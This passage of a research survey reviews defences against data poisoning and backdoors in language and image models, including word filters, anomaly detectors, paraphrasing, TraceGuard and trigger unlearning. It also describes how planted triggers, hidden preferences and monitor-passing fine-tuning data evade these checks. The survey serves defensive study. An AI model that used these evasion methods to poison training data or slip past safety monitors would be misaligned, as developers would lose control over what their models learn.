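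A more targeted approach turns the search for artefacts into a filter. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) calculated Gardner and colleagues' z-score for every word and label in a training set. They picked out the words whose scores were at least about 18 standard deviations from the average, and deleted the examples in which such a word occurred with the label it favoured. They did the same with grammatical structures, using the path from the top of a sentence's parse tree down to each word. The method does not need a trained model or data known to be clean.

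He and colleagues used four datasets to test three kinds of trigger: rare words, a whole sentence, and a fixed grammatical template into which a program paraphrased each text. The poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 95.9% of the time. The table shows the success rates after the word filter and the grammar filter were applied together. The rates in brackets are for a model trained on clean data, which sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake.

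| Dataset | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Grammatical template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 9.0% (9.0%) | 3.4% (2.9%) | 29.7% (16.9%) |
| Offensive language (OLID) | 32.8% (32.6%) | 37.1% (38.5%) | 59.3% (59.0%) |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.7% (0.6%) | 0.7% (0.7%) | 99.5% (4.1%) |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 5.6% (5.4%) | 5.2% (4.2%) | 19.1% (3.9%) |

Against attacks that use rare words or inserted sentences, the filtered models are about as safe as models trained on unpoisoned data. A rare word is easy to find because it hardly ever occurs except where the attacker put it. Twenty per cent of the film reviews is about 13,500 examples, and in a balanced dataset a word found only in those examples would have a z-score of about 116.

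A grammatical template contains no such word, but it does make some common words more frequent, which gives the word filter a weaker signal. Suppose a template adds "if" to 1,000 examples with the target label, and "if" already occurs in 10,000 clean examples, half of them with that label. The label's share among examples with "if" rises only to 54.5%, for a z-score of 9.5. An otherwise unused word added to the same 1,000 examples would score 31.6. Deleting the examples that contain "if" and have the target label would also remove 5,000 clean ones.

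Filters can catch most poisoned examples and still fail to stop an attack. On AG News, the two filters together caught 92.8% of the examples that followed the template, but the attack still worked 99.5% of the time. The training set had 108,000 articles, 21,600 of them poisoned, so about 1,550 poisoned articles remained. These were evidently enough for the attack to work, which fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the share removed.

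Few attackers could poison 20% of a dataset, so He and colleagues repeated the template attack at lower rates, using only the word filter. With 1% of the data poisoned, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 4.4% on QNLI and from 75.6% to 38.2% on the film reviews. Two existing defences that look for clusters in a model's internal representations had almost no effect on QNLI when 10% of the data or less was poisoned. The word filter works better against this attack, but an attacker needs to poison far less than 1% of a pretraining corpus. The filter also relies on counting labels, which a pretraining corpus doesn't have.

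Later studies tested triggers based on style. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports an F1 score above 80% for its own filter wherever a style-based attack had worked. (F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.) The same filter performed poorly against an attack that uses many ordinary words, each of which slightly favours the target label.

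In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the trigger is the emotional tone of a sentence. A clustering filter called CUBE ranked poisoned examples no better than chance. ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence improbable, also failed, because no single word did so. The paper concludes that defences aimed at individual words or local features are inherently ineffective against style. That conclusion seems too strong. In He and colleagues' tests, ONION left even rare-word triggers working at least 99.8% of the time, so its failure on emotional tone is little evidence about tone in particular. A defender who suspected tone could have a classifier label each example's emotion, then calculate a z-score for the label "angry" as for any word.

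Hu and colleagues point out that their planted declarations, which read as ordinary prose, offer filters of this kind little to detect.

### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns what most of the data looks like and flags whatever differs, so it does not need a list of features. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested three such detectors and a language-model judge on 5,040 clean maths examples and 100 poisoned ones. Each poisoned example paired a request for a question about some topic, such as matrices, with an ordinary maths question. The poisoned examples were meant to make the fine-tuned model reveal questions that other people had contributed, which is not the usual aim of a backdoor.

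A detector called CVDD achieved the best overall result when it examined only the responses. It found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, for an F1 score of 0.378. It caught roughly 38 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 65 clean ones. The language-model judge, which rated each example for quality and safety, found only 4.1% of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.024. These results are unsurprising because the poisoned responses were normal maths questions with nothing harmful or badly written in them.

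Counting repeated requests might have worked better than any of the detectors, because the 100 poisoned examples seem to have repeated only about five requests between them. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates, then set the detectors to flag about 2% of the remaining data. When a detector called DATE examined only the instructions, it found 40% of the poison, but just 2% of what it flagged was poisoned. These figures are consistent with DATE finding two of only five distinct poisoned instructions. An attacker could get round a count of repeated requests by varying the wording.

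### Rewriting the text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before pretraining. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives the rewriting. They took pages that had already passed every filter, inserted four kinds of poison, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Each row of the table is based on about 250 to 310 documents.

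| Planted material | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 70.0% |
| Claims that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| The trigger attached to the harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, so it keeps a fluent claim and drops meaningless characters. Without rewriting, an attacker has to try 186,000 pages to plant 250 documents. If a developer rewrote the entire corpus, that number would rise to about 285,000 for a claim and 2.8 million for text that depends on its trigger. A developer who also trained on the original pages would lose this protection.

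Text that survives cleaning can still lose some of its effect. Only 34.3% of the documents with company claims kept the question-and-answer format, which had helped such claims persist through fine-tuning in Graf and colleagues' largest model. Harmful answers that lose their trigger can no longer form a hidden backdoor, but the answers themselves remain in the training data.

Mateos Salles reached a more pessimistic conclusion in his thesis. He inserted words that indicated the label into film reviews, then had language models paraphrase the reviews. With three of the models, names and amounts such as "Shakespeare", "Houston" and "$5" survived about 37% to 82% of the time. A fourth model kept far fewer, but only because its paraphrases were poor. Web-page markup survived 3% to 7% of the time. The models often worked a stray name into the sentence. One review that called a film an "effective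 but too-tepid biopic", with "Argentina" added at the end, became a review of a biographical film about Argentina. This makes the planted word look natural, so a later filter that looks for improbable words would miss it, though a z-score would still reveal it.

His results do not fit a simple rule about meaning. In a separate experiment, country names survived in only about 20% of cases, far less often than city names, though differences in the set-up may partly explain this.

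Grammar correction removed even less than paraphrasing, which makes sense because a correctly spelled name is not a grammatical error. Two correction tools each left between 73.5% and 95.1% of the inserted names and amounts in place, and 69.5% to 86.8% remained after both had run.

To see whether the remaining words still mattered, Mateos Salles fine-tuned a classifier on paraphrased reviews and then added the opposite class's word to each test review. This changed 62.4% to 85.2% of the predictions. But he ran this test only where at least 75% of the inserted words had survived paraphrasing, so it does not support his broader claim that much lower survival rates are also enough.

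An earlier experiment in the thesis suggests that they may not be. Adding the word led to a wrong answer in 18.8% of cases with survival rates of about 3% to 21%, compared with 50.1% without paraphrasing. The same type of classifier got 20% to 24% of reviews wrong in tests without inserted words. If the 18.8% includes ordinary mistakes, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the effect.

The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Rewriting works well against gibberish but poorly against claims and many names. It can also miss poison that does not depend on any particular word. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden preferences in a fine-tuning dataset, and they persisted even after another model paraphrased every example.

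Rewriting can introduce artefacts of its own. Mateos Salles trained three classifiers on paraphrased reviews without any inserted words. One of them, DialoGPT-medium, scored 78.6% on other paraphrased reviews but only 59.4% on the originals, so it apparently relied on the paraphrasing model's style. Another lost about 4 points compared with training on the originals, and the third lost nothing. The risk is greater if a team rewrites only part of its data, because the style of the rewriting will predict the label if most of the rewritten pages belong to one class.

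### Balancing and diversifying the data

The usual remedy for natural artefacts is to change the data so that the artefact no longer predicts the label. Doing this by deletion can remove most of the data. In the two-cue example at the start of the report, the artefact indicates the correct class in 950 of every 1,000 examples. To make it uninformative, a team has to keep the 50 examples in which it is wrong and only 50 of the others, which discards 90% of the data. Ideally, a model trained on the remaining examples would use only the genuine cue, so its accuracy on ordinary data would fall from 95% to 80%. An attacker would gain nothing by setting the artefact, but an ordinary accuracy test would show only the drop in accuracy, not this benefit.

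Giving the 50 exceptions more weight avoids deleting any data. Each would have to count 19 times as much as an ordinary example, so one mislabelled exception would do as much harm as 19 ordinary mistakes. A large model may also just memorise the exceptions.

Adding the artefact to examples of every class, as Salman and colleagues did with the yellow square, usually takes less work. This breaks the link between artefact and label without losing any data, but it only works if the artefact leaves the correct label unchanged. That is true of a watermark pasted onto a photograph, but adding "no" to a sentence may reverse its meaning.

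Balancing one feature can unbalance another. Suppose 400 reviews mention pizza and 250 of them are positive, so a team deletes 100 of the positive ones. Suppose "cheese" occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and 50 of the deleted reviews mentioned it. Now "cheese" occurs in 50 positive and 100 negative reviews, which makes it an artefact associated with the negative label, with a z-score of about −4. The team therefore has to repeat the search after every round of deletion. Balancing single words also doesn't balance combinations such as "not good", as Schwartz and Stanovsky showed.

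Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, but adding data from other sources can, because an artefact of one source may be absent from the others. However, combining sources can also create a new artefact. Suppose one hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, 90% of them from ill patients, and another supplies 1,000, 10% of them from ill patients. Even if neither collection contains an artefact, the hospital's tag indicates the correct diagnosis 90% of the time in the combined dataset. Murray and colleagues describe much the same problem in post-training data. A team can avoid it by keeping label proportions similar in every source.

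Deleting data does not always lower accuracy much. He and colleagues' combined filter removed 3.5% to 37.6% of the clean examples, depending on the dataset and attack, but accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on average. On the unpoisoned version of the offensive-language data, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.2%. They suggest that a similar gain on poisoned data came from removing spurious correlations, but differences this small are within the variation between training runs. Test data with the same artefacts would also hide much of any real benefit.

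### What each step removes

The figures in this table come from particular datasets and attacks, and they could be quite different elsewhere.

| Step | What it removes | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Files that changed after the maintainers listed them | Anything planted earlier, and all natural artefacts |
| Blocklists | Pages from known hostile sites | Undisclosed sites, which supplied 88.5% of the anti-AI tool output found in Common Crawl |
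| Deduplication | Repeated pages and images | Text that a tool generates afresh for each request |
| Quality filters | Most web text, especially oddly formatted pages | Fluent errors, including 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code |
| Deletion by z-score | Nearly all examples with inserted rare words or sentences | Some examples with a grammatical trigger, enough in one dataset for the attack to work 99.5% of the time |
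| Anomaly detectors | At best 40% of topic-based poison | At least 60% of it |
| Paraphrasing | About 99% of random characters and 93% of meaningless triggers | About 65% of fluent claims, and many names |
| Grammar correction | Up to about 30% of inserted names and amounts | The other 70% or more |
| Balancing | The link between a known feature and the label | Features that nobody has listed, and combinations of balanced features |

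## Why no filter can catch every planted artefact

Better classifiers and longer blocklists could narrow many of the gaps in these filters. But no filter can close them all from the data alone, because the data may not contain enough information to tell a planted artefact from a natural one.

### A planted trigger can look like a natural feature

Most defences against poisoned data look for outliers. This approach comes from robust statistics, which studies how to learn from a dataset when an adversary has chosen a small share of it. The field's guarantees depend on knowing something about the clean data, for example that its values roughly follow a bell curve. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out that nobody has such a description of photographs, and argues that without one, a detector cannot separate planted triggers from ordinary features.

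An attacker can choose a plausible trigger. In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs. Models trained on the result leaned towards "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. The altered photographs were fairly realistic and still correctly labelled, and hats already appeared occasionally in ImageNet. Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to plant anything. In CIFAR-10, for example, adding antlers to an image makes models more likely to answer "deer".

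A dataset might contain 500 photographs of cats in hats. An attacker may have planted them, or they may come from a website for people who dress up their cats. If the files are identical in both cases, a detector that uses only the files must give the same result for both, so it is wrong in one of them. To improve on this, its designers have to assume something about natural data or about attackers.

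Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a formal version of this. Their detector sees the training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data, but not how the attacker chooses poison. Its error rate must stay below α for every attack whose distribution overlaps the clean one by at most β. If the number of possible examples is infinite, some attack always reduces the detector to guessing. If the number is finite but large, the training set must contain at least about

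√(β × possible examples × ln(1/(2α)))

examples. There are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. For an overlap of 0.1 and an error rate of 25%, the required number of training images has about 3,700 digits.

Suppose clean images are spread evenly over all possible images, and the attacker draws only from a secret tenth of them. Each of the attacker's images looks like a normal draw. The only clue is that images repeat more often when drawn from the smaller set. But as in the birthday problem, repeats are unlikely until the sample size is about the square root of the number of images in that set.

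Real photographs are far from this worst case because they occupy a tiny, highly structured part of all possible images. The theorem rules out a detector that works against every attack on every kind of data, but Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific situations. They also observe that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, so their false-alarm rates on clean models are unknown.

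### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* identifies the assumptions behind several existing kinds of defence and how each can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the model | An attacker who knows the defence can make them blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | A hat breaks the rule and still looks natural |
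| Training on poison does not improve accuracy on clean data | Correctly labelled poison may improve it |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Models also need many rare features, so the resulting guarantees cover only a few poisoned examples |

The researchers propose a different assumption, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To define strength, they consider models trained on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with a given feature when exactly k training images contain that feature. The margin is the model's score for an image's labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. The feature's strength is

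s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more training image with the feature. If raising k from 0 to 200 lifts the margin from −6 to 4, the average strength over that range is 0.05. A backdoor that works must be strong at some value of k, because the margin is low without any poison and high with all of it. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could use that one instead, and the researchers see no reason for a defence to single out the weaker one. This makes sense for someone looking for a model's worst weakness, but less sense for someone who wants to remove every planted trigger.

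The detector searches for the strongest feature without a list of candidates by looking for a group of images that strongly affect one another. The researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts its margin based on which other images were in the training set. The formula's weights estimate how much each of the other images helps the model with that image. Poisoned images help one another because they share the trigger. Finding the best group would take too long, so the search starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as the sum of the weights within the group increases. After many searches, the defender deletes the images that appear most often in the resulting groups, usually 10% of the dataset.

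In tests of eight attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 10.7% and 75.6% without a defence. Deleting the images flagged by the new detector and retraining raised it to between 83.1% and 85.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older method, which assumes that poison doesn't help with clean data, did slightly better on triggered images in six of the eight tests. But in one test with correctly labelled poison, it reached only 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the new detector.

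The detector at first failed on an attack that poisoned 5% of the data. Each random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the networks had learned the trigger so thoroughly that one more image made no difference, which left the measured strength close to zero. Strength scored only 60.9 at separating poisoned from clean images, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the researchers used random subsets of 30%, with about 750 poisoned images each, the score rose to 99.3. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one worked.

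Clean datasets also have a strongest feature, so the detector might delete a natural artefact, which would reduce the model's exposure, or the only pictures of a rare dog breed. The detector is impractical for a pretraining corpus because nobody could train 100,000 models on different parts of one, but the argument behind it applies to data of any size.

### What the argument leaves possible

A defender who knows the trigger, or can list likely ones, can still search for it. The word filter from He et al., for example, made attacks with rare words almost useless by treating words with an unusually strong link to one label as triggers.

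Defenders can also use information from outside the files. If all 500 cats in hats came from a domain that somebody bought last month, defenders have a good reason to exclude them, even if the pictures look harmless. The argument does not apply here, because the evidence now differs between the two possible histories of the dataset.

Pichler and colleagues' limit also covers detectors that examine a trained model to determine whether someone poisoned its data. Testing the model still helps, because a defender may only need to know whether someone can steer it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* concludes that such a test doesn't have to recover the planted trigger, because other changes to the input can activate the same weakness. A positive result doesn't prove tampering, since untampered models have natural backdoors too.

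### Poison that shows up only in a group

Many filters score each example separately, for instance by checking whether a caption suits its picture. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker can make every pair plausible without weakening the attack. However, the attack still depends on the poisoned examples pushing the model in the same direction. If each of 400 examples raises the score of the attacker's answer by 0.01, together they raise it by 4. If each raised or lowered the score by 0.01 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net change of only 0.2.

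TraceGuard therefore searches a collection of captioned images for relationships between examples that such a shared push might leave. It uses public pretrained encoders, which turn images and text into vectors, so the defender can run it before training. For one of its six measurements, it finds the ten images most similar to a given image and averages the similarity between its caption and theirs. A low value means the caption is unusual for that kind of picture. Another does the same in reverse, starting from similar captions. Two more compare an example's neighbours among images with its neighbours among captions. The last two measure how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and whether deleting it would make the caption fit its neighbours better.

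Each measurement also picks up unusual but harmless examples, so TraceGuard combines the measurements into five rankings and looks for examples in the top 10% of several. It chooses how much to delete by finding a group that ranks near the top much more consistently than the rest of the data. It can then use uncommon phrases shared within the group to add missed examples and drop unrelated ones. The table shows averages over 19 attack set-ups.

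| Filter | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| Vision-language model that checks each pair (VDC) | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Similarity between image and caption (CLIPScore) | 36.5% | 4.6% |

When models were trained on the filtered data, the attacks' success measure was at most 1% in 13 set-ups, although one of these attacks had hardly worked before filtering. As with He and colleagues' filters, removing most of the poison was not always enough. In one set-up, TraceGuard found 91.3% of the poison, but the success measure rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, removing all the poison lowered that attack's success rate to 1.6%.

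An attacker who knows about TraceGuard can weaken it. In one attack, using two alternative wordings of the target text cut the share of poison found to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. In another, altering both images and text cut detection to 1%, but also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4% to 8.1%. The second result gives some support to the idea that hiding a group's combined effect also weakens it, but the first shows that the attacker can lose little by doing so.

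TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% in one that mixed several sources. Natural differences between sources can evidently look like an attack.

These results probably do not extend to pretraining. For one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four tested rates below 5%, whereas Carlini and colleagues changed a CLIP model's answers by replacing 0.00025% of its data. Li and colleagues measured running time on up to about 600,000 examples, far fewer than the hundreds of millions in a large image collection. Most of the measurements also compare images with text, so a text-only corpus would need different ones.

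### Preferences hidden in ordinary answers

Draganov and colleagues tested poison that gives a filter much less to detect. They built on subliminal learning, in which a model fine-tuned on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions. They told a "teacher" model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it give short answers to prompts from a standard instruction dataset. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject or praise it. The remaining answers looked like data for teaching a model to be brief. One defines an API as "A software intermediary."

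Other models fine-tuned on these answers became much more likely to name the subject when asked for, say, a favourite leader or country. In earlier work, subliminal learning had largely failed between models from different families, but this attack worked even when GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on data generated by Gemma-3.

The researchers tried 11 treatments of the data, including random deletion as a control. They used word-frequency filters and language-model judges, with and without inside knowledge of the attack. They also tried paraphrasing, four kinds of outlier detection, and a classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison. The word filters and judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, close to the share of clean answers that the versions without inside knowledge flagged by mistake. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the favoured subject after some of these treatments.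 Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Subject | Random 10% removed | Judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Paraphrasing cut the effect by more than half for three of the four subjects, although Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal. It worked less well on the full GPT-4.1, where the rate for Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so the standard error is up to 7 points, and the apparent rise for the United Kingdom may be chance.

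The classifier had an unrealistic advantage because it had seen labelled poison for all four subjects. Even so, it chose correctly among five kinds of data only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Each answer therefore seems to contain very little evidence of the preference, though a better classifier, or one that judged many answers together, might find more.

Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the poisoned share. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew. Dependence on the share makes the attack much harder on a pretraining corpus, where an attacker could hardly supply 40% of the text. Draganov and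 colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and the danger is greatest for a team that fine-tunes on a large set of model-written answers from an outside source.

Questioning the finished model sometimes exposed the attack. With direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judge reported a problem in every evaluation of a model with the ordinary version of the attack, and in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. These questions worked much less well when the model showed the preference only after a trigger.

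A screen can also fail against an attacker who can practise on it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately one-sided stress test in which a Claude model wrote fine-tuning data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned. The monitor is one of several defences that Anthropic uses. This result, too, concerns fine-tuning, not pretraining.

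### Clean data that completes a backdoor

Clean data weakened the hidden preferences, but it can also strengthen planted behaviours. In one of several such cases, the German backdoor in *Homeopathic Learning* appeared only after the researchers added clean examples. The table shows how often models displayed each planted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Planted behaviour | Poison alone | Poison with clean examples |
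|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The German backdoor came from 5,000 lists of numbers that contained no German but were written by a model told to answer in German. The 19th-century persona came from 600 answers that gave obsolete names for birds, while the clean examples gave names still in use. For the misaligned answers, the total number of examples was fixed at 970, and replacing 80% of the poisoned examples with clean ones made the model behave worse. The last row is for a small image classifier whose trigger was a white patch.

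Longer training does not explain the German result. Models trained on the poison alone, for as many steps as those trained on the largest mixture, produced no German. Using 20 times as much poison produced at most 4% German.

The paper offers a simple regression as an explanation. Let t be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and g the part it attributes to the trigger, such as the name Michael. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples of the same task, training in effect minimises

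n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + n_c)t² + cg².

The first term is small when task and trigger together account for the behaviour. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to each. The paper assumes that a is much smaller than c, because a task affects far more of the input than a name does. Solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give g = 0.03. The model learns to link the behaviour almost entirely to the task, so the behaviour does not appear in ordinary conversation, even when the name does. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises g to 0.76, because they teach the model that the task alone does not call for the behaviour. Without clean examples, even 100,000 poisoned ones leave g at 0.03. Clean examples cannot make up for too few poisoned ones, though. With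 100 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones, g is only 0.06.

In the regression model, clean data from an unrelated task has no effect. This matches the German experiment, in which replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German. But the regression cannot explain why one language model, Gemma-3-4B, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

A filter that scores examples one at a time cannot reliably catch this kind of poison, because the same example can be nearly harmless in one training set and harmful in another. Testing a suspicious batch together with the data it will join would help, and removing the feature that distinguishes the batch might too. When the researchers deleted the names from every example, German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings tested. They suggest removing or standardising templates and tags that reveal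 where data came from, but have not tested this defence, which would also miss any distinguishing feature the team had not noticed.

The language-model experiments fine-tuned models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, mostly with LoRA, and did not test pretraining. A pretraining corpus contains clean text of almost every kind, so the necessary contrast is probably present from the start. But very rare poison may behave differently. In the German experiment, adding still more clean data weakened the backdoor again once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

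## Repairing the model and limiting the damage

Cleaning the data does not repair a model that is already trained, and many users never controlled the data. Users can still screen the model's inputs, change its weights or restrict what its outputs can cause. But researchers built most of the tools for this to counter planted backdoors, and these tools often fail against natural ones.

### Planted and natural triggers inside a model

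*Securing Code Understanding* measured how far planted and natural triggers move an input's internal representation in the 12-layer model CodeBERT. The planted trigger was measured in a poisoned model and the natural one in a clean model. The table gives the average distance over 1,000 code samples.

| Layer | Planted trigger | Natural trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.43 |
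| 7 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 6.66 | 1.94 |
| 12 | 7.82 | 2.82 |

In the first seven layers, the natural trigger has the larger effect. This may only be because the natural triggers were long, multi-word names, while the planted ones were short strings such as "rb". Between layers 7 and 8, the planted trigger's effect grows sixfold, but the natural trigger's effect grows gradually and never produces the separate cluster that many tools look for.

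Tools that scan a model for triggers typically run trigger inversion for every possible output and raise an alarm if one output is much easier to force than the rest. This exposes the attacker's target in a poisoned model, but in a clean model several outputs may be about equally easy to force, so none of them stands out even if all the triggers work. This may partly explain why existing scanners found so few of the natural backdoors in Tao and colleagues' 54 models.

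### Screening inputs, certifying answers and pruning

Tao and colleagues tested several other defences against natural triggers. One of them, STRIP, screens inputs while the model is in use by blending each one with many clean images and checking how much the model's answers vary. A planted patch usually dominates the blend, so the answer hardly changes, and STRIP rejects the input. Natural triggers rely on features that the model also uses for ordinary images, and blending dilutes them.

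The researchers set STRIP to reject 1% of clean images and counted a model as protected if fewer than 20% of the images with triggers got through. STRIP protected four of 20 ImageNet models against patches meant to work on every class. It protected one against patches meant for one particular class, and none against triggers that change an image's style or colours.

Certification aims for a stronger result, a guarantee that no patch up to a given size can change the answer. PatchCleanser does this by covering each part of the image in turn with a black mask and checking whether the answer stays the same, with a second round of masks if it doesn't. It certified 0.2% of images with natural patches and none with the three other forms of trigger tested. Tao and colleagues explain that the mask has to cover the trigger without hiding the object, which is impossible when the trigger is spread over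 much of the image. This explanation fits patches less well, because they are more compact than the other triggers. Another method, which certifies models against faint universal noise, also dropped to 0% on images with natural patches.

Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that a planted backdoor relies on neurons the model doesn't need for ordinary images. It hardly affected natural backdoors, presumably because they rely on the same neurons the model uses for ordinary images.

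### Retraining against generated triggers

Hardening a model worked better. During retraining, the defender repeatedly generates triggers that fool the current version of the model and adds them to training images, keeping the correct labels. Tao and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 classifier once with patches and once with triggers that alter the image's style. The table shows attack success rates before and after hardening.

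| | Original model | Hardened with patches | Hardened with style triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 93.1% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Small fixed patch | 95.0% | 26.9% | 82.1% |
| Patch that varies with the image | 75.4% | 11.5% | 52.9% |
| Colour filter | 47.6% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Change in style | 89.9% | 73.3% | 35.8% |
| Half of the image replaced | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hardening with patches lowered accuracy by two points and protected the model well against patches, but much less well against changes in style. Neither version helped when the trigger replaced half the image. Tao and colleagues suggest that hardening removes fine-grained features that the model had overfitted to, while the half-image triggers use real content from another class. Since people may misread such images too, a defender may not want the model to resist them.

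Before hardening a model, a defender therefore has to decide which forms of trigger matter. Stickers are probably a greater concern than colour filters for a camera that reads road signs, but someone attacking a service that accepts uploaded photographs can apply a filter as easily as a logo.

### Trigger inversion followed by unlearning

*Securing Code Understanding* had the most success with a method that finds triggers and then trains the model to ignore them. The method uses EliBadCode, a tool designed for planted backdoors.

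1. The defender chooses a target output y and some clean code samples. The tool limits its search to tokens that can legally appear in variable or function names.
2. It inserts a random name t into each sample x and calculates the average loss L(f(x ⊕ t), y), where f is the model and ⊕ means insertion. The loss is small when the model gives the target output.
3. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss, tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. It repeats this until it has an effective trigger.
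4. The defender builds a small set of examples in which the trigger no longer goes with the target output, and fine-tunes the model on them.

The last step, called unlearning, works much like adding a yellow square to images of every class, except that the defender doesn't have to know the artefact in advance. The table compares it with four other defences on defect detection, the task where natural triggers were most effective.

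| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Deleting training examples in a small cluster | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Deleting training examples with suspicious tokens | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| Limiting how strongly the model fits its training labels | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| Cleaning suspicious names from inputs | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Trigger inversion and unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

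Unlearning almost eliminated the attacks on CodeBERT and UniXcoder without lowering their accuracy. It made little difference to CodeT5, which was not very vulnerable to begin with. The two defences that delete training examples had no poisoned examples to find, so their mixed results may partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

Unlearning cut attack success rates on code repair from 2.3–5.9% to 0.7–2.7%, though several other defences did about as well on two of the three models. On summarisation, unlearning cut the rates by a third to three quarters.

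Unlearning also weakened the attacks on code search, but it made the search worse. On average, the altered code moved from 27% to 28% of the way down the results to 47% to 50%. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right code always comes first and 50 if it always comes second, fell by 2.5 to 4.6 points from about 82. The other defences lowered it by at most one point. The study calls the loss limited, but a developer who uses the search every day might notice it. Some loss is to be expected, because names like "filename" are often genuine clues.

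The researchers tested the repaired models with triggers from their original search, so these figures measure how well unlearning works on triggers that the search can find. The researchers warn that an attacker who finds a trigger the search missed could still succeed almost as often as before.

ScanNBT searches more widely than EliBadCode because it restarts without the tokens it has already used whenever ten attempts in a row bring no improvement. For one target in defect detection, distinct tokens made up 93% of all tokens in ScanNBT's triggers, compared with 21% in EliBadCode's. Both searches took about 15 minutes, but searches for summarisation and repair took roughly four to six hours per target. Neither tool can find triggers made from indentation or from the arrangement of loops, because gradients cannot guide changes to a program's structure while keeping the program valid.

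### What can remain after a repair

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested whether a repaired model still has a weakness after the known trigger stops working. The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in small image classifiers. To find out how a trigger affects the model, they averaged the internal features of images with and without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, d, in the model's feature space. They then altered each image slightly to maximise

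−loss(f(x), target) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩,

where φ(x) is the image's feature vector and β sets how much weight the second term gets. The first term pushes the model towards the target class, and the second pushes the image's features the way the original trigger did.

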